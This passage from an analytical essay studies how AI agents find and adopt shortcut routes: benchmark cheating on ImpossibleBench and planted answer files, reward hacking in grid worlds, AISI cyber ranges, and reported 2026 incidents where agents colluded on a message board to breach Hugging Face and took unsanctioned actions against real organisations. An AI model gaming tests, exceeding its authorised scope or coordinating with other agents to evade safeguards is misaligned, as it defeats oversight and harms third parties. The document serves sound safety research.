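However, the lack of an honest solution doesn't fully explain the cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared their ambiguous problems with the *ImpossibleBench* tasks from the same collection of programming puzzles. With a full set of tools, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of those impossible puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%, far less than on the ambiguous problems. They suggest that a model may be more willing to copy an expected answer when it is correct but differs from the model's own than when it is wrong.

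The two benchmarks also differ in what they count as cheating. Zhong and colleagues count only passing runs in *ImpossibleBench*. Gabor and colleagues also count failed attempts to cheat, but they put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category. These programs use a partial method, such as solving small inputs properly and guessing a fixed answer for large ones. Claude Code submitted such programs on 20.7% of the ordinary problems, so including them would raise its cheating rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

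We also can't conclude from the 78–100% range that newer models cheat more than older ones. Roth and colleagues do not report which set of *ImpossibleBench* tasks or which instructions they used, and both greatly affected GPT-5's rate in the original study.

Averaging the two benchmarks would not give a general rate either, because the result depends on the mixture of tasks, and nobody knows which mixture best represents the work that agents do in practice. If a typical model hacks 89% of ImpossibleBench tasks and 1% of EvilGenie tasks, it would hack 45% of a collection with equal numbers of each, but only about 10% of a collection with nine EvilGenie tasks for every ImpossibleBench task.

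Roth and colleagues' benchmark gives rates between these extremes. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks in a revised version of Terminal-Bench, so again every environment had a known short route. With the original task instructions, agents opened the planted files at rates from 22.7% for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these agents may not have realised the files were off limits, because the notice in the folder describes its contents but does not forbid reading them.

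The models' ranking also changed between benchmarks. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often (in 44.9% of its runs) but had the lowest hack rate on *ImpossibleBench*.

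## How discovery changes as routes get longer or better hidden

An agent that never cheats on a benchmark may have declined every route it found, or it may not have found any. In most environments we can't tell which, because nobody knows what routes exist. Hack-verifiable environments remove part of this uncertainty because the experimenters plant a route and log every use of it. The hack rate then depends only on whether agents find the route and adopt it. The experimenters can also hide the route more deeply and see how the rate changes.

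Roth and colleagues built their puzzle games of May 2026 this way. The agent can act only through a software wrapper around each game. The wrapper passes ordinary moves to the game and also offers a small simulated file system. In many of the games, one file contains the answer, and the wrapper records a hack whenever the agent reads it. Nobody has to judge a transcript, but the log records only what the agent did, not why.

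### Six levels of concealment

The most direct test of depth used Wordle, a game in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. Roth and colleagues ran five models 30 times at each of six levels of concealment. At level 0, the prompt told the agent where the answer file was. At level 1, the file was in the agent's starting folder among irrelevant files, so the agent had to list the folder's contents to see it. The file was one folder down at level 2 and two folders down at level 3. Level 4 added more irrelevant files and folders, and at level 5 the researchers also encrypted the answer and put the key somewhere else.

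Hack rates fell as the answer became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, two models from Chinese developers, read the file in every run at level 0, where the prompt told them its location, and in none at any higher level. With no hacks in 30 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate at a given level is below about 10%.

In the toy model, each additional step divides the chance of success by the same factor. These two AI models instead went from always finding the route to never finding it when it required one extra action, listing the starting folder. File operations did not count as turns in the game, so they could have looked around without using any, but apparently they didn't.

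Level 0 also differs from the others because its prompt tells the agent where the answer is. The agent may take this as permission to read it, so some of the fall may be in adoption rather than discovery. A version of level 0 that also told the agent not to open the file would help separate the two effects. But general reluctance is an unlikely explanation. Across 11 games with a planted answer, Qwen3.6-plus read the answer in 12% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 1.8%, yet they exploited planted bugs in the games' code in 50% and 40% of runs. These are also the two models that never used the shortcut in the ten-game Wordle series, which looks more like a failure to search than a refusal.

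Exploiting a planted bug takes more work than using an answer file, because the agent has to read the game's source code, notice the flaw and then use it in play. Yet the average hack rate across twelve models was 34.8% for the bugs and 12.7% for the answer files, probably because the source code was in a more visible place and reading it is a natural way to learn the rules. This suggests that a longer route can be easier to find than a shorter one if it is less hidden. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of hack were tested in different sets of games and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident.

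The two-player games allow a closer comparison because Roth and colleagues put two files in the same folder. One revealed the opponent's private instructions, and the other let the agent change what the opponent would read. An agent that found one file had effectively found both, so concealment can't explain why the average hack rate was 17.5% for the first and 3.8% for the second. The gap may reflect the extra step in the second route, where the agent must also write something, or agents may simply have been less willing to tamper with an opponent than to spy on one.

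### Difficulty, instructions and memory

Hack rates mostly rose when Roth and colleagues made the games harder, although the routes became no shorter or easier to see. In Wordle, for example, they only cut the number of guesses from six to two. In one transcript from the two-guess version, the model read the game's source code before its first guess. A player with six guesses can start playing and look around later, if at all.

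Instructions also affected how often the models hacked. The researchers told them only to win, to win while following the rules, or to win without any hacks or unintended behaviour. Each stricter wording lowered the hack rate for all five models, but even the strictest did not eliminate hacking. Pressuring the models, for instance by saying that another model would replace them if they lost, had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even hacked less under pressure. The researchers found this decrease counterintuitive, but it may be noise because there were only ten runs for each combination of model, game and wording.

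Memory matters most for depth, because a model that discovers a route late can still keep using it, as some did in the ten-game Wordle series. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of discovering a route in each game. If it forgets the route between games, it will use it in two games out of ten on average. If it remembers the route and always uses it again, the average is about 6.4. It has to search only once, and after that it needs only the actions that repeat the route. Hack rates from separate runs can therefore greatly understate how often the same model will hack in a long deployment with persistent memory.

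### When the shortcut is nearer than the intended plan

A route's depth matters less if the compliant plan is even deeper. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They took a set of older test environments, small grids in which an agent moves one cell at a time, and converted them to text for language models. In several of the grids, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

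In one grid, the designers want the agent to race around a circuit, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off the same cell. GPT-5-mini fell into this two-cell loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Their visible reward rose, but their hidden scores did not improve and sometimes got worse. The researchers explain that the models were competent enough from the start to find a nearby way of earning reward, and settled on it before they discovered the safe one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a training term that rewarded more varied behaviour solved the problem.

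In cases like this, the compliant plan takes longer to find, so a training process that settles on the first rewarding strategy will favour the shortcut.

The prompts in these experiments left out the goal and the safety rules, so the agents did not know what the designers wanted. This explains only part of the result. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from about −9 to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction.

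### Planted answers in 89 terminal tasks

Most real agents work with code and files rather than games. Roth and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark has 89 terminal tasks with a planted folder of solutions and tests. They ran five agents on each task under five levels of instruction, and 2,183 of the 2,225 runs finished. The table shows the percentage of finished runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

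| Model | No added instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

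For the first four models together, the rate fell from 33% with no added instruction to 18%, 4%, 1% and 1% with the four successive instructions. The route had the same number of steps in every condition. If anything, the instructions made it easier to find, because the later ones described the planted files and the last one named the folder. The decline must therefore be mostly in how often the models used the route once they had found it.

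Roth and colleagues regard the second column as the most realistic, because developers can ask an agent not to exploit flaws but usually don't know which flaws exist. That general request only halved the hacking by these four models. Most of the remaining reduction came with the next instruction, which warned of an information leak without identifying it. A developer could give that warning without finding the route, but would have to suspect the right kind of flaw.

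Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, opening the files more often after the general warning than without it, although a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine. A warning that the environment may contain a vulnerability also hints that there is something to find. In one transcript, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution would count as exploiting a vulnerability and decided that using it was legitimate.

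The wording of the ban also mattered. Gemini's rate was higher when the instruction named the folder than when it prohibited opening solutions and tests in general. In one run, GLM-5.2 took the ban on reading the folder literally and concluded that it could still use the files in other ways. This resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, because the narrow ban still allowed a similar action that served the same purpose.

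These rates count only the planted routes, so the true hack rates could be higher. Some of the recorded hacks were also done openly. On one task with no added instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without using them.

### Early discovery in the terminal, late discovery in the games

Agents in the terminal tasks that opened the planted files usually did so early. According to Roth and colleagues, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, and most came in the first half. If agents had been equally likely to open the files at any moment, and 26% had done so by the end (the overall rate after the general warning), half of the first hacks would have come in the first 46% of the run rather than the first quarter.

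There is some doubt about which runs this covers. The paper attributes the timing to 160 runs with the general warning, but its results table lists only 113 hacks under that warning and 158 with no added instruction. The pattern is probably real, since both conditions used the same tasks and files, but the exact proportions are less certain.

Models discovered the route early in the terminal tasks but often needed several games in the Wordle series. Part of the difference comes from the units, because the terminal figure is progress within a single run and the Wordle figure is a count of whole games. The tasks also begin differently. An agent with a coding task normally starts by looking through its workspace, where it is likely to notice an extra folder with a note describing its contents. A Wordle player can win honestly without opening any files, so it finds the answer only if it looks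 for something the game doesn't require.

The timing figure also leaves out runs without a hack, which made up about three quarters of the runs after the general warning. We can't tell how many of those agents never saw the folder and how many saw it and left it alone. The figure shows only that the agents who opened the files tended to do so early, so a shorter time limit would be a poor defence against routes like this one.

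As in the games, agents hacked more on harder tasks, with difficulty measured by how long models took to solve a task honestly. Agents may be more willing to open the files when they expect the honest solution to take a lot of work. Harder tasks could also give them more time to come across the files, but this is unlikely to be the main reason because so many of the hacks came early.

### What the verifier's source code adds

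An agent needs no special knowledge to use an answer file. Other routes depend on an idea that is hard to come up with, and whether an agent finds them depends a great deal on what it can read. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. On one task, attacking agents that could read the verifier's source code found one route twice, while no agent found it in 49 attempts without the source. The researchers note that an agent could in principle have reached the same idea by reasoning about how the verifier calculates its score. The source code made the route easier to think of but no shorter.

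This is weak evidence on its own. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many attempts the agents with the source made, but their rules allowed up to ten rounds of three attempts per task. If the agents used all 30, a split this favourable to them would occur about 14% of the time even if the source made no difference.

The two groups may also have faced different verifiers. The agents with the source attacked verifiers that the researchers' system patched after each successful attack, so they had to keep looking for new routes. If the others attacked the original verifier, most of them probably had an easier route. On another task with the same verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks before any patches. Agents that stopped at the first working route would have had no reason to look for a more obscure one.

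A more systematic comparison in the same study supports the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues alternated attacks and patches until the attacker could find nothing new. When each task had only its own patches, attackers without the source ran out of routes by the second round, and those with it by the eighth. When tasks shared patches, attackers without the source ran out by the fifth round, while those with it were still finding new routes after 14 rounds. All the attackers used the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the extra routes came from access to the source and not from a more capable agent.

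Hiding the source code therefore makes some routes effectively deeper but doesn't remove them. They become shallow again once the code leaks or someone publishes the idea, as the experiment with eight published ideas on Terminal-Bench showed.

### A route with 32 steps

The planted files were only a few actions away. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tried a much longer route. Its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI, experts built the chain of weaknesses into the network, and the agent starts with access to it. The agent is also told to carry out the attack. The test therefore measures only whether the agent can find and complete the steps of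 a route known to exist, not whether it would choose to take that route.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

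A planner that picked the right option half the time at each step, like the guided planner in the toy model, would finish a 32-step route about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If the steps are equally hard and independent, an agent needs to get past each one about 96.3% of the time to finish the route 3 times in 10, and about 98.4% of the time to finish it 6 times in 10. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the success rate. This means length can seem to give strong protection against one model but give much less against a slightly better one.

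The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, a model that averaged 16 steps should have finished about one attempt in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. A few difficult steps may have stopped most attempts. The percentages also measure how often an agent eventually gets past a step, which may take several tries. AISI let the agents use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) per attempt, and the models were still making progress at that limit.

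The agents could also make mistakes freely, since the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Detection is where length should help most, because every additional step is another chance to catch the intruder. Suppose an agent can complete any step, but each step carries a risk that a defender notices and ends the attempt:

| Risk of being stopped at each step | Completes 2 steps | Completes 32 steps |
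|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 19% |
| 10% | 81% | 3% |

Without detection, a long route protects a network only against agents that can't complete the steps. The AISI results show that some agents can now complete a long chain of steps in an undefended network, but not how they would do against defenders who respond.

They also do not show that an agent with an ordinary task would start on such a route. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 did not list a folder when nobody had told them about the answer file. Mythos Preview completed dozens of steps, but it had been told to attack. These are different models on very different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the number of steps an agent can complete when directed is a poor guide to how far it will search on its own.

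### A hardened network with no planted route

In The Last Ones, AISI knew a route existed because its experts had planted one. It later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

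AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by an unrelated technical problem. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but that is still a large change from a model that failed every time.

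Nobody designed the route, so it has no step count to compare with the earlier 32, and time is the best available measure of its difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models were given only the objective and had to develop new techniques. The route was long, but these agents could complete it reliably. We can't infer from the success rate how many routes the network contained, since all 23 successes could have used the same one.

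Zero Energy provides better evidence than the earlier networks about whether routes exist. A security company helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, yet at least one route remained. However, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and Mathur quotes the researchers as saying that the models in effect started from inside. The result therefore doesn't show that a route existed from the intended starting point.

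The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security, one of the network's standard protections was turned off, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

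## What the 2026 incidents show about chance and deliberate effort

AISI told its agents to attack the simulated networks, but in several 2026 incidents, agents started on long routes that nobody had asked them to take. The records of these incidents are some of the best evidence on whether agents find routes by chance in ordinary work or only through sustained effort.

### The tasks behind the Hugging Face intrusion

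The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. It also left out the products' system prompts and automatic review of risky actions. Instead, it relied on isolation, giving the agents no direct internet access and intending to keep them apart from one another.

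The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI on METR's behalf and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

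The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. According to OpenAI, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. We would expect this from the share of successful plans that get around a safeguard, which is 100% when the task is impossible.

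Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. That would be at least 269 tasks, compared with 198 that no model had solved. Unless the estimate is too high, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks that cannot be solved with the specified vulnerability.

OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up and were more likely to use the board the longer they could work. Agents took much longer to find the routes in these runs than to find the files that Roth and colleagues planted, which they usually opened early.

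### A cheat on the first night and days of further work

The agent that started the main message board was already looking for a way to cheat, but not for other agents, when it discovered that it could leave messages. It used the discovery to ask for help only seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before that, but this agent didn't know about it.

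Two such discoveries within a day don't show that any one agent was likely to make them, because lucky finds become almost routine when a company runs enough agents at once. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding something, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%.

Within hours, agents on the board had a general way to produce the correct flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues understand that submitting these flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI had not implemented. Many agents spent the next few days trying to fool or tamper with the scorer they imagined, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

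A short circumvention plan was therefore available on the first night, but the agents pursued a much longer one because they expected a safeguard that didn't exist. The length of the plan an agent attempts depends on the safeguards it expects as well as the real ones. Expecting that safeguard might have made a less persistent agent give up, or return to honest work if its task allowed any, though these agents mostly had no honest solution available.

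The route into Hugging Face took sustained effort. An agent asked the board for Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 9 July. A day later, another agent found some that their owners had exposed on the internet. An agent first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, about 54 hours after the main board began. Once an agent could run its own commands there, the group needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative access to several parts of the company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Those events came from many agents and include failed attempts and duplicated effort, so their number doesn't measure the depth of the route.

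Accounts of the agents' motives have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's August report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead found that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted this, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

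The transcripts also show that many of the agents saw something wrong. They stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting people, but none did.

These findings on motive are tentative. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications of motive carefully. They also warn that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, and that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

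### One discovery shared among hundreds of agents

Before the first agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort against the company. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, participation rose to over 90% within hours. Most of these agents could learn the hardest part of the route by reading a message.

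Sharing progress matters most for routes with several stages. Suppose a route has five stages, and any one agent has a 1% chance of getting through each. An agent working alone has a one in ten billion chance of completing the route, and the chance that any of 1,000 separate agents succeeds is about one in ten million. Now suppose that whenever one agent gets through a stage, all the others can start from there. The group then needs only one success at each stage, so 1,000 agents complete the route more than 99.9% of the time. The simulation by Ozer and colleagues leaves this effect out because it treats every run as independent.

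Real sharing is less efficient than this, because agents duplicate work and misunderstand each other. But the agents on the board could also run experiments that made no sense for an agent working alone. Some volunteered for tests likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. One agent, close to the end of its budget, arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after its run had ended. Wijk and colleagues believe that even very long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached some of these results alone.

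Sharing can also spread mistakes. Agents on the board warned newcomers not to look at the flags, because they thought the scorer would disqualify anyone who had seen one. A newcomer that had never heard of the supposed check might have submitted the flag and passed. Sharing made agents less likely to use this short route, even though it made the long route into Hugging Face much easier.

A discovery can also reach agents that never communicate with the one that made it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the work that had first obtained that access.

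Training can pass on discoveries too. OpenAI traces the first improvised notes between agents to May, when training tasks depended on files that the agents couldn't reach. The first recorded attempt to get around this restriction failed on 8 May. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information in the notes. OpenAI trained the research model during this period and found that training had rewarded some unauthorised probing, which became more common over one of the training runs. It thinks training probably also made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

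The 700 participants are strong evidence that agents will adopt a route that others have opened, but much weaker evidence about how often an agent finds such a route, because most participants followed the same few discoveries.

### Unsanctioned actions in 122 AISI runs

A second incident occurred in AISI's own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents being tested on two cybersecurity challenges took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). With 122 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%.

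The agents' task was to attack a simulated network and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI disabled the models' cyber classifiers and gave the agents live internet access, but didn't tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, lists the disabled safeguards and the missing instructions among five factors that AISI thought might have contributed.

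Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Comparing the models fairly would require knowing how many of the 122 runs each had. The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, whereas actions spread at random across all 122 would have affected about 18. This suggests that an agent that crossed the boundary once was more likely to cross it again, although some runs may have offered more opportunities.

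AISI's explanation of the motive resembles the findings about Hugging Face. IT Brief UK reports that AISI believes the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective. OpenAI likewise describes the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as attempts to find a path into the simulated network. But persistence may not be the full explanation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and reports that AISI had not expected actions this severe.

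### From security tests to ordinary work

The 8% figure comes from two challenges on which AISI had found a problem, so it may overstate the rate across all of its tests. A broader AISI study found similar rates for a wider range of misconduct. The Decoder reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks that had clear rules and an intended solution. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4 the highest, cheating in 67 of 475 runs. These figures include shortcuts and workarounds inside the test environment, most of which are presumably far less serious than acting against a real organisation.

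In September, AISI tested models for unsanctioned actions in a simulation, where they could do no harm. It reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were out of scope and nobody had asked the models to attack them. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off.

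Astra looks much better in a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI's system card describes a test on tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and concludes that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. The flagged cases included bypassing a production safeguard and reading private messages with a credential the agent had extracted.

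| Setting | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% of runs | Not in the comparison |
| AISI's September simulation | Unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | Serious flag | 0.13 per 100 tasks | 0.06 per 100 tasks |

The rows count different things, so we can't use them to calculate how much more dangerous security work is. But the last two rows show that Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol in coding work, yet attacked more than four times as often in AISI's simulation. A single number for how inclined a model is to leave its authorised scope would hide this reversal.

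The incidents are a poor sample of what agents do, because we hear about them only when something goes wrong and someone notices. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports another case, in which Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. We can't calculate a breach rate from this without knowing how many runs there were.

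The agents in these cases also had unusual tasks and unusually few restrictions. Their job was to attack software, so they already had the skills and a reason to think about weaknesses. OpenAI had set some of them impossible tasks by mistake, and AISI had left the limits on internet use unclear. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that using the software and system prompt from its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Those experiments changed the agents' instructions and setup but did not make the tasks solvable, so impossible tasks alone don't explain the behaviour.

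Ordinary work can still produce serious cases if there is enough of it. At the rate in OpenAI's simulation, a million coding tasks would produce about 630 serious flags for Astra. If agents can pass on what they find, a few such cases could be enough to give many other agents a way around the safeguards.

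## Whether closing routes uses up the supply

Developers usually close a route when they learn that agents have used it to get past a safeguard. Each closure removes a noticeable share of the routes if an environment has only a few, but if it has thousands, the next agent will find another one close by, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. Security researchers have long argued about whether fixing software flaws uses up the supply, and they have decades of data on it.

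### Sparse or dense

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier joined a debate over whether US intelligence agencies should keep the software vulnerabilities they found for use in attacks or disclose them so that vendors could fix them. A vulnerability is a programming mistake that gives an attacker access to a system. Schneier argued that the answer depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, every fix improves security, and defenders can find and fix most of them. If they are plentiful, which Schneier thought was probably true, the US and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing those that one country finds barely hinders the other.

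Schneier added that some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went undiscovered for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Such coincidences would be very rare if there were an enormous number of vulnerabilities and everyone found them at random. Partly for this reason, he thought the government should usually disclose the vulnerabilities it finds.

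Dan Geer, another security researcher, addressed the question in a keynote speech that August, which he quotes in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014). He argued that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value. He believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy every one on the market, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them all. He warned that machine-written software might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

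Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) gives a third answer, which is that flaws are sparse within a well-studied project such as the Chrome browser, but the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly. Researchers can therefore make one project much safer without making software as a whole much safer. The same could be true of agents if developers can harden a particular verifier but agents keep getting new environments.

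### Estimating how many flaws remain

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested borrowing a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count the frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. With flaws, two teams search the same program independently. If they find n1 and n2 flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

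N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50, with 10 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, there are 200 in total. Together, the teams have found 80, so 120 would remain. If the teams had 40 flaws in common instead, the estimate would be 50, and they would have found all of them.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, both teams find the easy ones, and the estimate is too low. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 1,000 hard ones, which each team has a 1% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 40 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. They will have about 32 easy flaws in common and probably no hard ones. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 32, or about 78, although the program has 1,050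 flaws.

Geer cites a 1993 study in which Vander Wiel and Votta recommend grouping flaws by how easy they are to find and estimating each group separately. In the example, this correctly gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 easy flaws. But the teams will usually have no hard flaws in common, and the formula then gives no finite answer. The estimate can also be too high, because two teams that examine different parts of a program will have few flaws in common even if there are few to find.

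Geer's second method uses repeated searches that remove whatever they find. If two equally thorough searches each find the same fraction of the flaws present, the starting number is

N = n1² / (n1 − n2).

If the first search finds 78 flaws and the second finds 57, there were about 290 at the start. If the searches keep finding the same number, the formula again gives no finite answer. Geer suggests that flaws may be too dense in that case for removals to reduce them. The method assumes that each search takes the same effort and that nobody adds new flaws between searches.

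### Decades of flaw reports

The best-known study of whether fixing vulnerabilities reduces the supply is Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006), which followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security, for 7.5 years and fifteen versions. It found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code at the start. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these vulnerabilities declined over time. The code changed or added in each version had at most about one reported vulnerability per 30,000 lines, though Ozment and Schechter expected this figure to rise as people reported more.

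*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but recent developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. This fits Errata Security's answer, because old code can run low on flaws while new code adds more.

Not all the evidence points to a shrinking supply. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) found that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which we would expect if fixes made little difference to the supply. But a constant rate can have other causes. One reader commenting on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) had seen projects issue security patches at a constant rate, but almost all the patches were for newly released code.

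A decline in fixes could mean that flaws are running out or that fewer people are fixing them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 379 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and two server programs. For Mozilla and one of the server programs, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured the effort of finding flaws more directly. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Using more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs, the study found that exponentially more machines find the same flaws exponentially faster, but find new ones only linearly faster.

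A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. A random input triggers the first flaw one time in ten, the second one time in 100, and so on, down to one time in ten billion for the last. A thousand inputs will reveal about three flaws, and a million will reveal about six. Each further flaw takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before.

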